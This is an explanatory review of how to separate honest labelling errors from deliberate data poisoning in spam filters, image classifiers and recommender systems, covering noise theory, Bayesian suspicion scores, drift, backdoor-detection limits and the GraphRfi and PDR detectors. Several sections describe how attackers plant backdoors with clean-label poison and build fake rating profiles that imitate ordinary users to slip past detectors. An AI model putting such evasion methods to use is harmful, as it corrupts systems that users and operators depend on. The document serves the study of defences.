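# Telling honest labelling errors from deliberate data poisoning in user-generated training data

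## Why a single wrong label does not reveal intent

Many machine-learning systems learn from material that their users supply. A spam filter learns from people who press "spam" or "not spam", and a chatbot learns from the thumbs up or down that readers give its answers. Each training record pairs an input (the email or the answer) with a label (such as "spam" or thumbs down). Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so wrong labels push it towards wrong outputs.

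People often mislabel records without intending harm. They misread, click in haste, meet ambiguous records, or disagree with one another in good faith. Wrong labels of this kind are called label noise. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training records to change what the trained model does. A poisoned record is one that an attacker has supplied or altered, and a fake user is an account that an attacker creates or controls to poison data. Some attackers want the model to perform worse overall. Others want a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err when a chosen trigger is present (such as a sticker on a road sign) and behave normally otherwise.

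In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes similar attacks on Gmail. Spammer groups reported spam as "not spam" in bulk, making at least four large attempts to shift the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Suppose a subscriber who likes a tacky newsletter moves it out of the spam folder, and a spammer's account does the same with the same message. The two records are identical, but the operator still has to keep or delete each one. Treating an honest record or user as malicious is a false positive, and letting a poisoned record through is a miss. The operator can only tell the two cases apart using information from outside the record, which in practice means looking at many records together and making assumptions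 about how honest people and attackers behave.

### Noise and poisoning in learning theory

Learning theory has a precise version of this distinction. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) separates noise from poisoning by how the records are selected. Under noise, chance determines whether each record can be corrupted as it is generated, and there is no budget or choice of targets. Under poisoning, an attacker chooses which records to corrupt, within a budget fixed in advance.

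The simplest noise model is random classification noise. There are two possible labels, and each label flips with the same probability η (eta), which is below one half. Suppose a classifier has some true error, the share of inputs it gets wrong, and the operator can only measure how often it disagrees with the noisy labels. Disagreement arises in two ways. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − η) × true error, or the label has flipped and the classifier is right, which happens with probability η × (1 − true error). Adding the two gives

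observed disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

With η = 0.2, a classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. Both rates are high, but the more accurate classifier still has the lower one. This holds for any pair of classifiers because disagreement rises linearly with true error. Given enough data, an operator who picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements will pick a good one.

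Noise has narrowed the gap from five percentage points to three, so it takes more records to detect. Diochnos proves a bound in which the number of records needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. That is about 2.8 times the noise-free figure at η = 0.2 and 25 times at η = 0.4. At η = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so no amount of data helps.

Honest mistakes are rarely spread so evenly, because some records are harder to label than others. The Massart noise model fits human raters better because it allows each input its own flip rate, as long as every rate is below one half. The perfectly correct classifier still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels. But the order among imperfect classifiers can change, because an error on a record that people mislabel 40% of the time adds far less to the observed disagreement than an error on one that people almost always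 label correctly.

Now put an adversary into the noise. In malicious classification noise a coin still decides which records are open to corruption, but a hostile party decides, for each of those, whether to flip the label, and may base the decision on everything that came before. One might expect this to be much worse. It isn't. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan according to which the same number of records suffices as under random noise. The worst the adversary could do at any open record was to flip it, and random noise already does that. Each flip the adversary declines to make gives the correct classifier one disagreement fewer, and a bad classifier gains at most one as well, so the lead of the correct classifier never shrinks. (The theorem assumes a finite list of candidate classifiers with the correct one on it.)

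In this scheme, a malicious participant who cannot choose targets still counts as noise. A platform that assigns records to raters at random, and does not let them decline, puts a hostile rater in roughly the same position as Sloan's adversary. An open website lacks this protection because users choose what they rate.

An example near the end of the chapter shows how much the choice of targets matters. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the right label depends only on how many ones a string contains, so the learner takes a majority vote among the training labels at each count. Say the operator wants a true error below 10%. An attacker picks a group of counts that together make up slightly more than 10% of all inputs and corrupts a bare majority of the labels at each one. This means corrupting slightly more than 5% of the training labels. The vote is then wrong for the whole group,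 and the learner's true error is at least 10%, however large the dataset. With enough records, random flips at 5%, or even at 40%, would not have changed the result of any of those votes.

The overall share of wrong labels is therefore a poor sign of an attack, since an honest but careless crowd can easily get 5% of labels wrong. Honest errors also reduce the number of labels the attacker has to corrupt. If 20% of the labels in the chosen group are already wrong by accident, the attacker needs to corrupt only another 30% of the group's labels to reach a majority, or about 3% of the whole dataset instead of 5%.

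In some cases, no method can recover the truth. Suppose chance again decides which records the adversary can change, but the adversary may now replace both the input and the label. Diochnos proves a classic result by Kearns and Li using two inputs, a common one that makes up 90% of the data and a rare one that makes up 10%. Two candidate rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one. At each opportunity, the adversary submits the rare input with the wrong label. If the adversary can replace one record in eleven on average, the rare input appears with each label equally often, and the data has the same distribution whichever rule is true. No learner can therefore tell which rule is true, however much data it sees.

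### Ten labels from one user

Operators need to know how suspicious to be, but they rarely need certainty. The standard tool for estimating the right level of suspicion is Bayes' rule, which uses evidence to update the probability of a claim, such as "this user is an attacker". The prior is the probability before considering the current evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards.

Suppose that 1% of users are attackers, that honest users mislabel 20% of records and that attackers mislabel 80%. The platform checks one record from a user and finds the label wrong. Among 10,000 users, 80 of the 100 attackers and 1,980 of the 9,900 honest users would have mislabelled that record. The wrong label therefore raises the chance that this user is an attacker from 1% to 80 out of 2,060, or 3.9%, so the user is still very likely to be honest.

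More labels quickly provide stronger evidence of intent. The odds that the user is an attacker start at 1 to 99. A wrong label is four times as likely from an attacker as from an honest user (0.8 against 0.2), so each one multiplies the odds by four. A right label is four times as likely from an honest user, so each one divides the odds by four. Eight wrong labels and two right ones therefore multiply the odds by 4^6, or 4,096. The odds become 4,096 to 99, about 41 to 1, which gives a posterior probability of 97.6%.

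Many detection schemes rest on a calculation like this one, but its result depends on its inputs. If attackers are one user in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the same eight wrong labels give an 80% probability that the user is an attacker. The calculation also treats the ten labels as independent draws at the same error rate. If an honest user happens to receive ten hard records, of the kind people mislabel 45% of the time, and gets eight wrong, the standard calculation gives 97.6%, while using the 45% error rate gives about 12%.

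An operator can estimate the 20% from a trusted sample, a small set of records whose labels someone has checked and believes correct. If the noise is purely random, the operator can do so without a trusted sample. Diochnos shows that the disagreement rate of the best available classifier then approaches the noise rate, provided the correct classifier is among the candidates. That estimate would count an attacker's wrong labels along with everyone else's.

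The more serious problem is an attacker who anticipates this test and mislabels only 20% of records, the same rate as an honest user. Every label is then equally likely from either kind of user, so it leaves the odds unchanged, and the posterior stays at 1% after ten labels or ten thousand. The attacker mislabels fewer records but still chooses which ones, and that choice caused the damage in the majority-vote example. The error count can't distinguish this attacker from an honest user, but other evidence might, such as which records the errors fall on or how closely several accounts resemble one another.

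### When honest behaviour changes

The discussion so far has assumed that honest users' behaviour stays the same, but in practice it changes over time. Concept drift is a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) first classifies drift by what changes. In real drift, the correct answer for a given input changes, as when doctors revise which illness a set of symptoms points to. In virtual drift, the inputs change while the correct answers stay the same. The paper's example is a weather model built on autumn data that starts receiving winter data. Often both happen together, which Khan and Sadaoui call mixed drift.

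They also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, one pattern replaces another at a definite moment, as when the COVID-19 pandemic changed consumer behaviour. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist until the new one predominates, as when tastes in a product shift. Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages with no clear boundary between old and new. In recurrent drift, an old pattern returns, such as holiday shopping each year.

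Drift matters because a platform seldom knows that a label is actually wrong. It knows only that the label disagrees with a reference, such as an older model or an earlier round of answers. If users' honest opinions about what counts as spam change and the reference is not updated, their labels start to look wrong.

Suppose that 60% of honest labels now look wrong, while the rate for attackers stays at 80%. The same user again has eight wrong labels out of ten. Each wrong label now multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and each right one multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Together, the ten labels multiply the odds by about 2.5. The odds are then 2.5 to 99, and the posterior probability of an attacker is 2.5%. A detector that still uses the old 20% rate for honest labels computes 97.6%, as before.

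The table gives the same results as head counts for a platform with 10,000 users, 100 of them attackers.

| Evidence about a user | Attackers who match it | Honest users who match it | Chance the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label checked, and it is wrong | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| Eight wrong of ten, honest error rate 20% | about 30 | about 0.7 | 97.6% |
| Eight wrong of ten, honest labels look wrong 60% of the time | about 30 | about 1,197 | 2.5% |

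A platform that kept banning everyone with exactly eight wrong labels would now remove about 1,200 honest people to catch 30 attackers. It would also remove the people whose labels reflect the change, and those labels are needed to update the model.

To update the honest error rate, the operator would have to measure it on users known to be honest, but which users are honest is what the operator is trying to determine. Khan and Sadaoui observe that a new pattern has to remain stable for some time before a detector can tell it from noise. This requirement helps filter out accidents, which do not persist in one direction, but a patient attacker can meet it. In adversarial drift, an attacker produces an apparent change in the data so that the model will adapt to it.

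The speed of a change does not reliably separate drift from poisoning in the cases that matter most here. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written jointly with American, British and New Zealand agencies, calls the distinction "crucial" and suggests that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change more likely to be an attack. This may well hold for crude attacks. But the pandemic caused abrupt change that was honest, and one of Khan and Sadaoui's examples of incremental drift is fraudsters who move step by step from stolen credit cards to virtual cards and bots. The agencies also ask operators to hold user feedback to the security standards they apply to training data, which is sounder advice because it does not depend on guessing the attacker's pace.

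### A floor under every test

Perhaps a cleverer test would do better than counting errors. There is a limit to how much better, and it is easy to derive. Any test amounts to a set of observations that lead to a flag. The false-positive rate is the probability that honest data fall in that set, and the catch rate is the probability that an attacker's data do. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event; it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The catch rate can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most this distance. Since the miss rate is 1 minus the catch rate,

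false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) states the bound in an equivalent form, for the average of the two error rates, and notes that the best possible test attains it. That test requires exact knowledge of both distributions.

In the worked example, the distance between honest users and attackers on a single label is 0.6, so the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Flagging everyone with a wrong label achieves this minimum, with 20% false positives and 20% misses. Ten labels lower the minimum to about 4%. After the drift, the minimum with ten labels is about 49%, even if the operator knows the new honest rate exactly. Recalibration corrects the old detector's false confidence, but no calculation on those ten labels can lower the minimum,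 because honest users and attackers now look more alike. When the attacker fully matches the honest distribution, the distance is zero and no test does better than a coin toss.

A detector that does respectably against the bound can still be useless in practice, because the bound weights both error rates equally, while honest users may outnumber attackers a hundred to one. AUROC, the most common summary score for detectors, has the same problem. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad record above a random good one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the worked example, the single label has an AUROC of 0.80 for telling attackers from honest users, with ties counted as half, yet 96% of the people it flags are honest.

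Real operators do not know the attacker's distribution. Pichler and colleagues prove that, without it, no detector works against all attackers when the range of possible records is unlimited. For any detector, there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing. With a finite range, the problem is solvable in principle, but the training set required is impractically large for all but the smallest tables of data. They add that detection can succeed in specific settings where the defender has some idea of the attack. They also complain that almost all published defences were tested only on models that contained a backdoor, with no false-positive rate reported for clean models, which is a serious omission given the arithmetic above.

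Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make the same point with pictures in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A dataset could also contain many cats that happened to be wearing hats, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag this pattern. In their other example, a model trained on the original, unaltered data answers "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a picture, so in that sense the data already contained a backdoor. They conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

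### Poison with correct labels

The hat experiment also exposes a gap in the whole approach of looking for wrong labels, because every label in it was right. Poison of this type goes by the name "clean-label". The attacker alters the input slightly, leaves a label that any human checker would confirm, and relies on what the model picks up from the alteration. (There is an opposite type, a backdoor made only of wrong labels on untouched inputs, the subject of *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026).)

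Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They retrained only the last layer of an existing image network to tell dogs from fish, adding a single poisoned image to the 1,800 or so honest ones. Each attack was meant to make the network misclassify one particular test image. The attacks succeeded on all 1,099 test images they tried, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attacker, since the retrained layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When they retrained the whole network on a different image set, they needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

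A search for wrong labels cannot find poisoned records that are labelled correctly. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that handle both images and text, lists this as a known weakness of cleaning methods that look for inconsistent labels. The Bayesian calculation counts these records as evidence of honesty, because each correct label divides the odds that the user is an attacker by four. A fake user who supplies ten correctly labelled poisoned records therefore looks safer than almost any honest person on the platform.

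Human inspection doesn't solve the problem either. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators examined the output of 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisoned records whose labels were intact. The paper's own method starts from a small trusted sample of records that experts have verified as clean and, unusually, a few that experts have verified as poisoned. It then flags other records by their resemblance to either group. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks that use no trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the data. It therefore removed at most roughly 500 honest images, or about one for each poisoned image removed. The image collection was fixed, so the data did not drift during the tests.

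## Fake ratings that imitate ordinary users

Online shops and film sites often choose what to recommend using collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from other people's. If two users agree on most of the films they have both rated, one user's opinion of a new film helps to predict the other's. A seller can exploit this by creating fake users who give high ratings to the seller's product or low ratings to a competitor's.

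A second reader can check whether an email is spam, but nobody can check whether a stranger really thought a film was worth two stars. A trusted sample of ratings therefore has to come from people the operator trusts.

### Separate tests for careless and planted ratings

In *Detecting Noise in Recommender System Databases* (2006), O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre divided bad ratings into natural noise and malicious noise, their terms for label noise and data poisoning. Natural noise included users' own mistakes and errors from imperfect ways of collecting ratings. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) still uses this division, sorting defences into those against malicious attacks, such as fraudster detection, and those against natural noise, such as cleaning the data.

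Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues (2021), in *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems*, describe how the 2006 test for natural noise worked. An administrator selected trusted user data and trained a prediction algorithm on it. The test then scored a rating by its distance from the prediction:

score = |actual rating − predicted rating| / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating).

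A rating counted as noise if its score exceeded a threshold. On a five-star scale, a one-star rating for a film predicted to get four stars scores 3/4, or 0.75. Al Jurdi and colleagues report that the average prediction error fell after the noisy ratings were removed.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score measures how far a rating is from the prediction, not whether the user was careless. Someone who dislikes a popular film gets the same score as someone who clicked the wrong star. A fake user may score lower than both. If its ratings of other films stay close to the predictions, they score near zero, and a five-star rating for a promoted film with a prediction of three scores only 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would delete the honest user's low rating and keep the whole fake profile.

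The same three researchers had published a different test for planted profiles in 2004, which looks for users who agree too closely. To predict someone's rating of a film, this type of recommender finds similar users who have already rated it. The test splits these users into two groups and compares their average ratings of the film. If the averages are far enough apart, the test treats the film as under attack and drops the group whose ratings vary less, on the theory that fake users with a common purpose give their target much the same rating.

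They tested this on data from MovieLens, a film-rating site whose records researchers often use. At every attack size, at least 75% of the users in the group the filter kept were honest. But the group it dropped also contained many honest users, especially when the attack was small. When there was no attack, filtering raised the average prediction error by around 10%. Pichler and colleagues found that most backdoor defences lack this kind of measurement on clean data. A film that divides honest viewers can also produce two groups with different average ratings.

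### How much honest ratings vary

Both tests need an estimate of how far honest ratings stray, which researchers can get directly by asking the same person to rate the same item twice. Al Jurdi and colleagues describe a study by Amatriain and colleagues in which 118 people rated films from a Netflix collection in three rounds. People were more consistent at the ends of the scale than in the middle. They were also more consistent when they rated films in quick succession, though one might expect haste to have the opposite effect. These results suggest that natural noise produces at least some pattern, although Al Jurdi and colleagues write elsewhere that it produces none.

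In another experiment they review, users of the film site MoviePilot rated films a second time. Their new ratings typically differed from the old ones by 0.61 points (the square root of the average squared difference). The site's own predictions were typically off by about 1.8 points, measured the same way, so most of the prediction error came from something other than the users' inconsistency. This makes the 2006 test less reliable, at least on a site like MoviePilot, because a large gap between rating and prediction would more often come from an error in the prediction than from one in the rating.

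Filtering also affects some honest people more than others. Some researchers call users "easy" if they give similar ratings to films of the same genre, and "difficult" if they don't. In an experiment with no attackers, training only on the easy users improved predictions by 10% to 40%, but the difficult users generally received worse recommendations.

### Profiles fitted to normal behaviour

Early fake profiles were fairly easy to spot as a group because of the items they rated. Real people mostly rate items that are popular or suit their tastes, while a crude script picks items at random. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when the attacker chooses items the way real users do.

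The attack targeted a recommender that describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. It learns both lists from existing ratings and uses the same film list for every user. Fake ratings can therefore shift a film's numbers, which changes the predictions for honest users who have had no contact with the fake accounts.

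The experiments used a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, restricted to people who had rated at least 20 films. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings. They measured damage by how far the fake users moved the predictions overall and the average rating of one chosen film. In one variant the attacker promoted a film while disturbing the other predictions as little as possible, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would have seen little change.

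They compared two kinds of optimised profile. For the first, the attacker chose films uniformly at random and set the ratings to do the most damage. For the second, the attacker started from a prior, as the operator in the previous section did when judging users. This prior was fitted to normal users and consisted of each film's average rating and the spread around it. The attacker favoured profiles that were both harmful and plausible under the prior, with a single setting for how much weight harm received against plausibility.

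Li and colleagues measured stealth with a paired t-test comparing which films the fake and normal users had rated. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups chose films in the same way. The p-value was below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting chance as an explanation, for the profiles with randomly chosen films. It was about 0.7 for the imitators, so the test found no significant difference between them and normal users.

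Imitating ordinary users made the fake profiles somewhat less damaging. Li and colleagues show the damage in plots and describe the difference as slight. Both kinds of profile did more damage than a cruder attack that chose both the films and their ratings at random. A second recommender algorithm, tested on a smaller set of 1,000 users and 1,700 films, gave broadly similar results.

The p-values are limited evidence about detection. The t-test compared a group already known to be fake with a group already known to be normal, whereas an operator has to judge each account in a mixed crowd. The experiment produced no false-positive rate or count of honest users lost. Li and colleagues also chose the weight on harm partly by looking at the result of this same t-test, so the figure of 0.7 shows that an attacker can pass a test known in advance. Another test might still have caught the imitators,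 because the prior treats each film separately and so contains no information about which films the same person tends to like. Li and colleagues suggest looking for unusual correlations as a defence.

### The price of looking normal

A fake user whose ratings followed the honest pattern exactly, including those correlations, would on average do no harm, because the recommender would learn the same things from it as from a real customer. To change a prediction, an attacker has to make the fake users depart from the pattern somewhere. The attacker can make each departure smaller, but then needs more accounts.

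Fake users who give moderate ratings to avoid detection shift an average less, so an attacker needs more of them. Suppose 1,000 honest users give a film an average of 3.0 stars, and a seller wants to raise the average to 3.1. This takes 53 fake users if they give five stars, or 112 if they give four to avoid attention. A detector can therefore be useful even when attackers know how to evade it, since evasion more than doubles the number of accounts needed in this example, and a sudden batch of new accounts is conspicuous.

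This defence is weakest where a small change helps the attacker a lot. For example, a few mildly biased profiles may be enough to move a film from just below the cut-off onto a list of ten recommendations. There is little public evidence about which trade-off real attackers choose, because shopping sites have been reluctant to reveal the weaknesses they find in their own systems.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

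Recent results are consistent with imitation still working. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports a test on Amazon book ratings in which the AUROC for detecting the fake users in an existing type of attack was 0.55, barely better than guessing. But the attack put the promoted item in the top 20 recommendations of only about 0.15% of the users measured, so the low AUROC may reflect the faintness of the attack as much as the quality of the detection.

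The smallest attacks in the same paper used only five fake users, or 0.05% of the total, which implies about 10,000 users overall. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the honest users would remove about 100 of them to catch at most five fake ones.

Detectors can also use information that a table of ratings does not contain. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out suspicious users with behavioural checks that need little computation. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items those users rated and judges whether the choices make sense together. This targets a weakness of the 2016 imitators, which copied how people rate each film but not which films go together. The method was effective against six types of attack and also worked on previously unseen types. However, it could wrongly flag a family that shares one account and rates horror films,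 cartoons and gardening programmes.

Fake users who divide the work among themselves pose a further problem for checks on single accounts. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that a coordinated group of fake users made representative detectors less effective.

### When tastes change

A model of normal rating behaviour helps the operator find outliers, and it helps the attacker create fake ratings that don't stand out. Both can work from the same figures while users' tastes stay the same, but a change in taste tends to give the attacker an advantage.

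Suppose the operator's reference data show that 2% of users rate a certain old film. A television series then revives interest in it, and 6% of new users rate it. Out of 500 new honest users, 30 rate the film, but the expected number based on the reference data is ten, give or take about three. In a statistical test, this difference would count as overwhelming evidence that the newcomers are not normal. A group of 500 fake users built from the old figures would include about ten who rated the film and would pass the same test.

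If the operator refits the model to recent ratings, they must again work out which users are honest. The attacker can refit more easily, because any recent ratings that are mostly honest are enough. Li and colleagues' t-test depends on a fixed set of users known to be honest, whereas later recommenders such as GraphRfi and PDR re-estimate how suspicious each user is during training.

One definition of natural noise counts shifts in a user's preferences over time as errors, according to Al Jurdi and colleagues. Several methods they review replace a suspicious rating with the predicted one instead of deleting it. If the user's taste has changed, this puts the old opinion back into the data, and the next model learns from it. Researchers would be unlikely to notice the problem, because they have almost always tested these methods offline on stored ratings and scored them by prediction accuracy.

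Honest users sometimes behave like coordinated attackers. In autumn 2008, many video-game fans went to the shopping page of the game Spore to complain about its copy-protection software. Their ratings probably distorted the recommendations for the game for some time. They were apparently real customers with a genuine complaint, but in the ratings table they would have looked much like a competitor's campaign.

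A defence can avoid some of this trouble by looking at when users rate instead of what they like. Lathia divided ratings into successive time windows and removed those from users who rated in only one window. This eliminated the effect of a simulated attack. It also reduced the prediction error in several windows before the attack began, so losing the ratings of honest one-time users did no harm on balance. The rule makes no assumption about popular films, and a new fashion should not trigger it. But it does not remove fake users who return in a later window, so attackers can evade it by spreading their ratings over a longer period.

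## A recommender that revises its suspicion of each user during training

An operator who suspects an account can reduce the influence of its ratings on the recommender instead of deleting it, so an honest user suspected by mistake loses only some influence. This requires a good estimate of the probability that each user is fake. The Posterior-Detection Recommender (PDR) revises that estimate throughout training. Lai, Zhu and colleagues designed it after finding a weakness in an earlier system, GraphRfi, and described it in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022).

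### GraphRfi and its fixed labels

*GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes GraphRfi, a recommender with two parts that train together. The first predicts ratings. It treats the data as a network in which each rating links a user to an item, and summarises each user as a list of numbers. The list reflects the items the user rated, the scores they gave and features of their behaviour, such as how many products they have rated. The second is a detector that uses this list to estimate the probability that the user is genuine.

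The recommender uses this probability as a weight on the user's ratings:

rating loss = average of [probability that the user is genuine × (predicted rating − actual rating)²].

During training, a user whose probability of being genuine is 0.1 influences the recommender a tenth as much as a user whose probability is 1. The detector uses the recommender's average squared prediction error for each user as an input, on the assumption that genuine users behave predictably.

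In a test on Yelp reviewers, 30% of whom were labelled "fake", GraphRfi's detector found 99.2% of the users with that label, and 98.9% of the users it flagged had it. The test set contained about 6,500 users, which implies roughly 20 false positives among 4,500 genuine users. With all the fake users in the training data, GraphRfi's rating predictions on Yelp had a 15.5% lower error than those of a standard recommender with no detector.

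But the detector learned from fixed labels, which an operator usually has to get from another imperfect filter. To test what happens when that filter misses some attackers, Lai and colleagues added fake users to the data and labelled some of them "fake" and the rest "normal". During training, GraphRfi's suspicion of the correctly labelled fakes stayed high. Its suspicion of the mislabelled fakes kept falling until it was nearly as low as for real users, so the mislabelled fakes' ratings regained almost full weight.

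The detector's own loss explains this. For each user, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the user's label. If a user is labelled "normal" and the detector gives a 99% probability that the user is fake, the loss is 4.6. If it gives a 99% probability that the user is normal, the loss is 0.01. The penalty for contradicting a label has no upper limit, so a flexible network eventually learns to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones.

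### Labels as priors

PDR converts each user's label into a prior probability that the user is fake. This prior is 0.2 for a user labelled "normal" and 0.99 for a user labelled "fake", because the paper sets the chance that a "normal" label is wrong at p1 = 0.2 and the chance that a "fake" label is wrong at p0 = 0.01.

Everyone with the same label starts with the same prior, which is a simplification. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) describes "hidden fraud" (undetected cases labelled as normal) and argues that the chance of such an error depends on the case and its neighbours in the network.

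A neural network then uses the rating data to estimate the posterior probability that each user is fake. PDR weights each user's squared rating errors by the probability that the user is normal, as GraphRfi did with its detector's output.

If the network learned only to match the priors, it would output 0.2 for everyone with a "normal" label and couldn't tell those users apart. PDR instead uses a loss from *Resolving Label Uncertainty with Implicit Posterior Models* (Rolf, Malkin and colleagues, 2022), which was designed for training networks on labels that give only partial information about the correct answer. In one of the paper's experiments, each image of a handwritten digit was labelled only with a digit it did *not* show. The trained network still ranked the correct digit first for 97% of the images.

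Applied to users, the loss is

detector loss = sum over users and over both labels of [posterior × log(total posterior for that label ÷ prior)],

where the total adds up the posteriors of all users for that label. Dividing by the prior makes it cheaper to agree with the prior. The total makes a label more expensive as more users receive it, which discourages the network from calling everyone normal.

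The balance between these two effects depends on the ratio F/N, where F is the sum of all users' probabilities of being fake and N is the sum of their probabilities of being normal. Differentiating the loss shows that moving a user towards "fake" lowers the loss if the user's prior odds of being fake are above F/N, and moving them towards "normal" lowers it if those odds are below F/N. A prior of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. In the Yelp data that Lai and colleagues used, 7,739 of the 38,063 users have a "fake" label, so F/N is about 0.255 if F and N match the label counts.

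The loss therefore barely changes whether the network classes a Yelp user with a "normal" label as fake or normal, so the user's resemblance to other users can determine the result. The network tends to give similar users similar outputs, so a mislabelled fake whose ratings resemble those of known fakes will tend to share their high posterior. The prior counteracts this only weakly, because it adds at most log 4, or about 1.4, to the loss for classing such a user as fake, whereas GraphRfi's penalty has no limit. In the Amazon data, about half of the users have "fake" labels, so F/N is close to 1 and the loss pushes anyone with a prior of 0.2 towards "normal" much more strongly.

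This method depends on some users having different priors from others. Rolf and colleagues point out that if every record has the same prior, the loss is equally low whether the network assigns that prior to every record or confidently sorts records into groups of the right size, regardless of which records go into which group. In PDR, the users with "fake" labels break this tie. Rolf and colleagues also found that performance drops when the totals come from small batches of records, especially if a batch is likely to lack one of the labels.

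PDR also halves the network's raw scores before converting them into probabilities, which makes the network less prone to overconfidence. A score gap that would otherwise give a posterior of 0.98 then gives 0.88.

### How the priors move

Soft priors did not solve the problem completely. Lai and colleagues noticed that the posteriors gradually returned to the priors as training continued, probably because the network was overfitting. They therefore added a rule that changes the priors themselves. After each pass through the training data, PDR looks at every user's posterior probability of being fake:

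- If it is above 0.85, the new prior is 0.95 × old prior + 0.05 × posterior.
- If it is below 0.4, the new prior is 0.95 × old prior − 0.05 × (1 − posterior).
- Otherwise the prior stays the same.

The 0.05 is the update rate, α. Results are clipped to the range 0 to 1. The updates start only once the detector's AUROC for separating the labelled fakes from the other users in the training data reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 for the version built on GraphRfi. That AUROC is calculated from the same noisy labels that the updates are supposed to correct.

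The table shows how the prior of a user labelled "normal" changes under three constant posteriors, assuming for now that the thresholds stay fixed.

| Number of updates | Prior if the posterior stays at 0.9 | Prior if it stays at 0.35 | Prior if it stays at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.158 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.268 | 0.117 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 0.330 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.385 | 0 | 0 |
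| 11 | 0.502 | 0 | 0 |

With a posterior of 0.9, the prior takes 11 updates to rise above 0.5, but with a posterior of 0.1 it falls to zero in four. Under PDR, suspicion of this user therefore falls faster than it rises. The upward formula averages the prior with the posterior, so the prior approaches 0.9 more and more slowly. The downward formula subtracts an amount at every step and would take the prior below zero if the rule didn't prevent it.

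In the middle column, the posterior of 0.35 is higher than the prior of 0.2, so the ratings have made the user look more suspicious. But 0.35 is below the 0.4 threshold, so the rule counts it as confidence that the user is normal and reduces the prior to zero in six updates.

Quick clearing helps honest users who start with the wrong label. If someone with a "fake" label has a steady posterior of 0.1, their prior falls from 0.99 to below 0.5 in six updates and reaches zero in 15. It also helps fake users who look ordinary during the first few passes. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. PDR's loss has the same property because it divides by the prior, so any suspicion of a user with a zero prior makes the loss infinite. (A working program would probably replace the zero with a tiny number.) Once a user's prior reaches zero, their "normal" label is at least as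 rigid as it was in GraphRfi.

Unlike the Bayesian calculation for ten labels, where each label was new evidence, PDR reuses the same ratings on every pass, so it changes the prior without new evidence about the user. If the network is confidently wrong about someone, the rule moves the prior towards the mistake, and the next pass trains the network on that prior.

Lai and colleagues intended the thresholds to become stricter during training, but their printed formulas appear to have "min" and "max" swapped. As printed, the formulas raise the upper threshold to 1 after the first update. No posterior can exceed 1, so no prior could rise again.

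The lower threshold is evidently meant to fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the upper one to rise from 0.85 to 1, both in steps of 0.025. If they move once per update, a prior can rise at most six times. Even if the posterior stayed close to 1, the prior would rise from 0.2 to only about 0.41. With a steady posterior of 0.9, the prior would rise twice and stop at 0.27. The recommender can keep clearing users until the end of training, because the lower threshold stops at 0.2.

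So under the intended schedule, the rule alone can never make a user labelled "normal" more likely to be fake than not. It may still affect the user's weight, which depends on the posterior. A prior of 0.41 gives odds of about 0.7. On Yelp, this is well above the F/N of 0.255, so the loss would favour classifying the user as fake. On Amazon, where F/N is near 1, it would not.

### Tests against injected users

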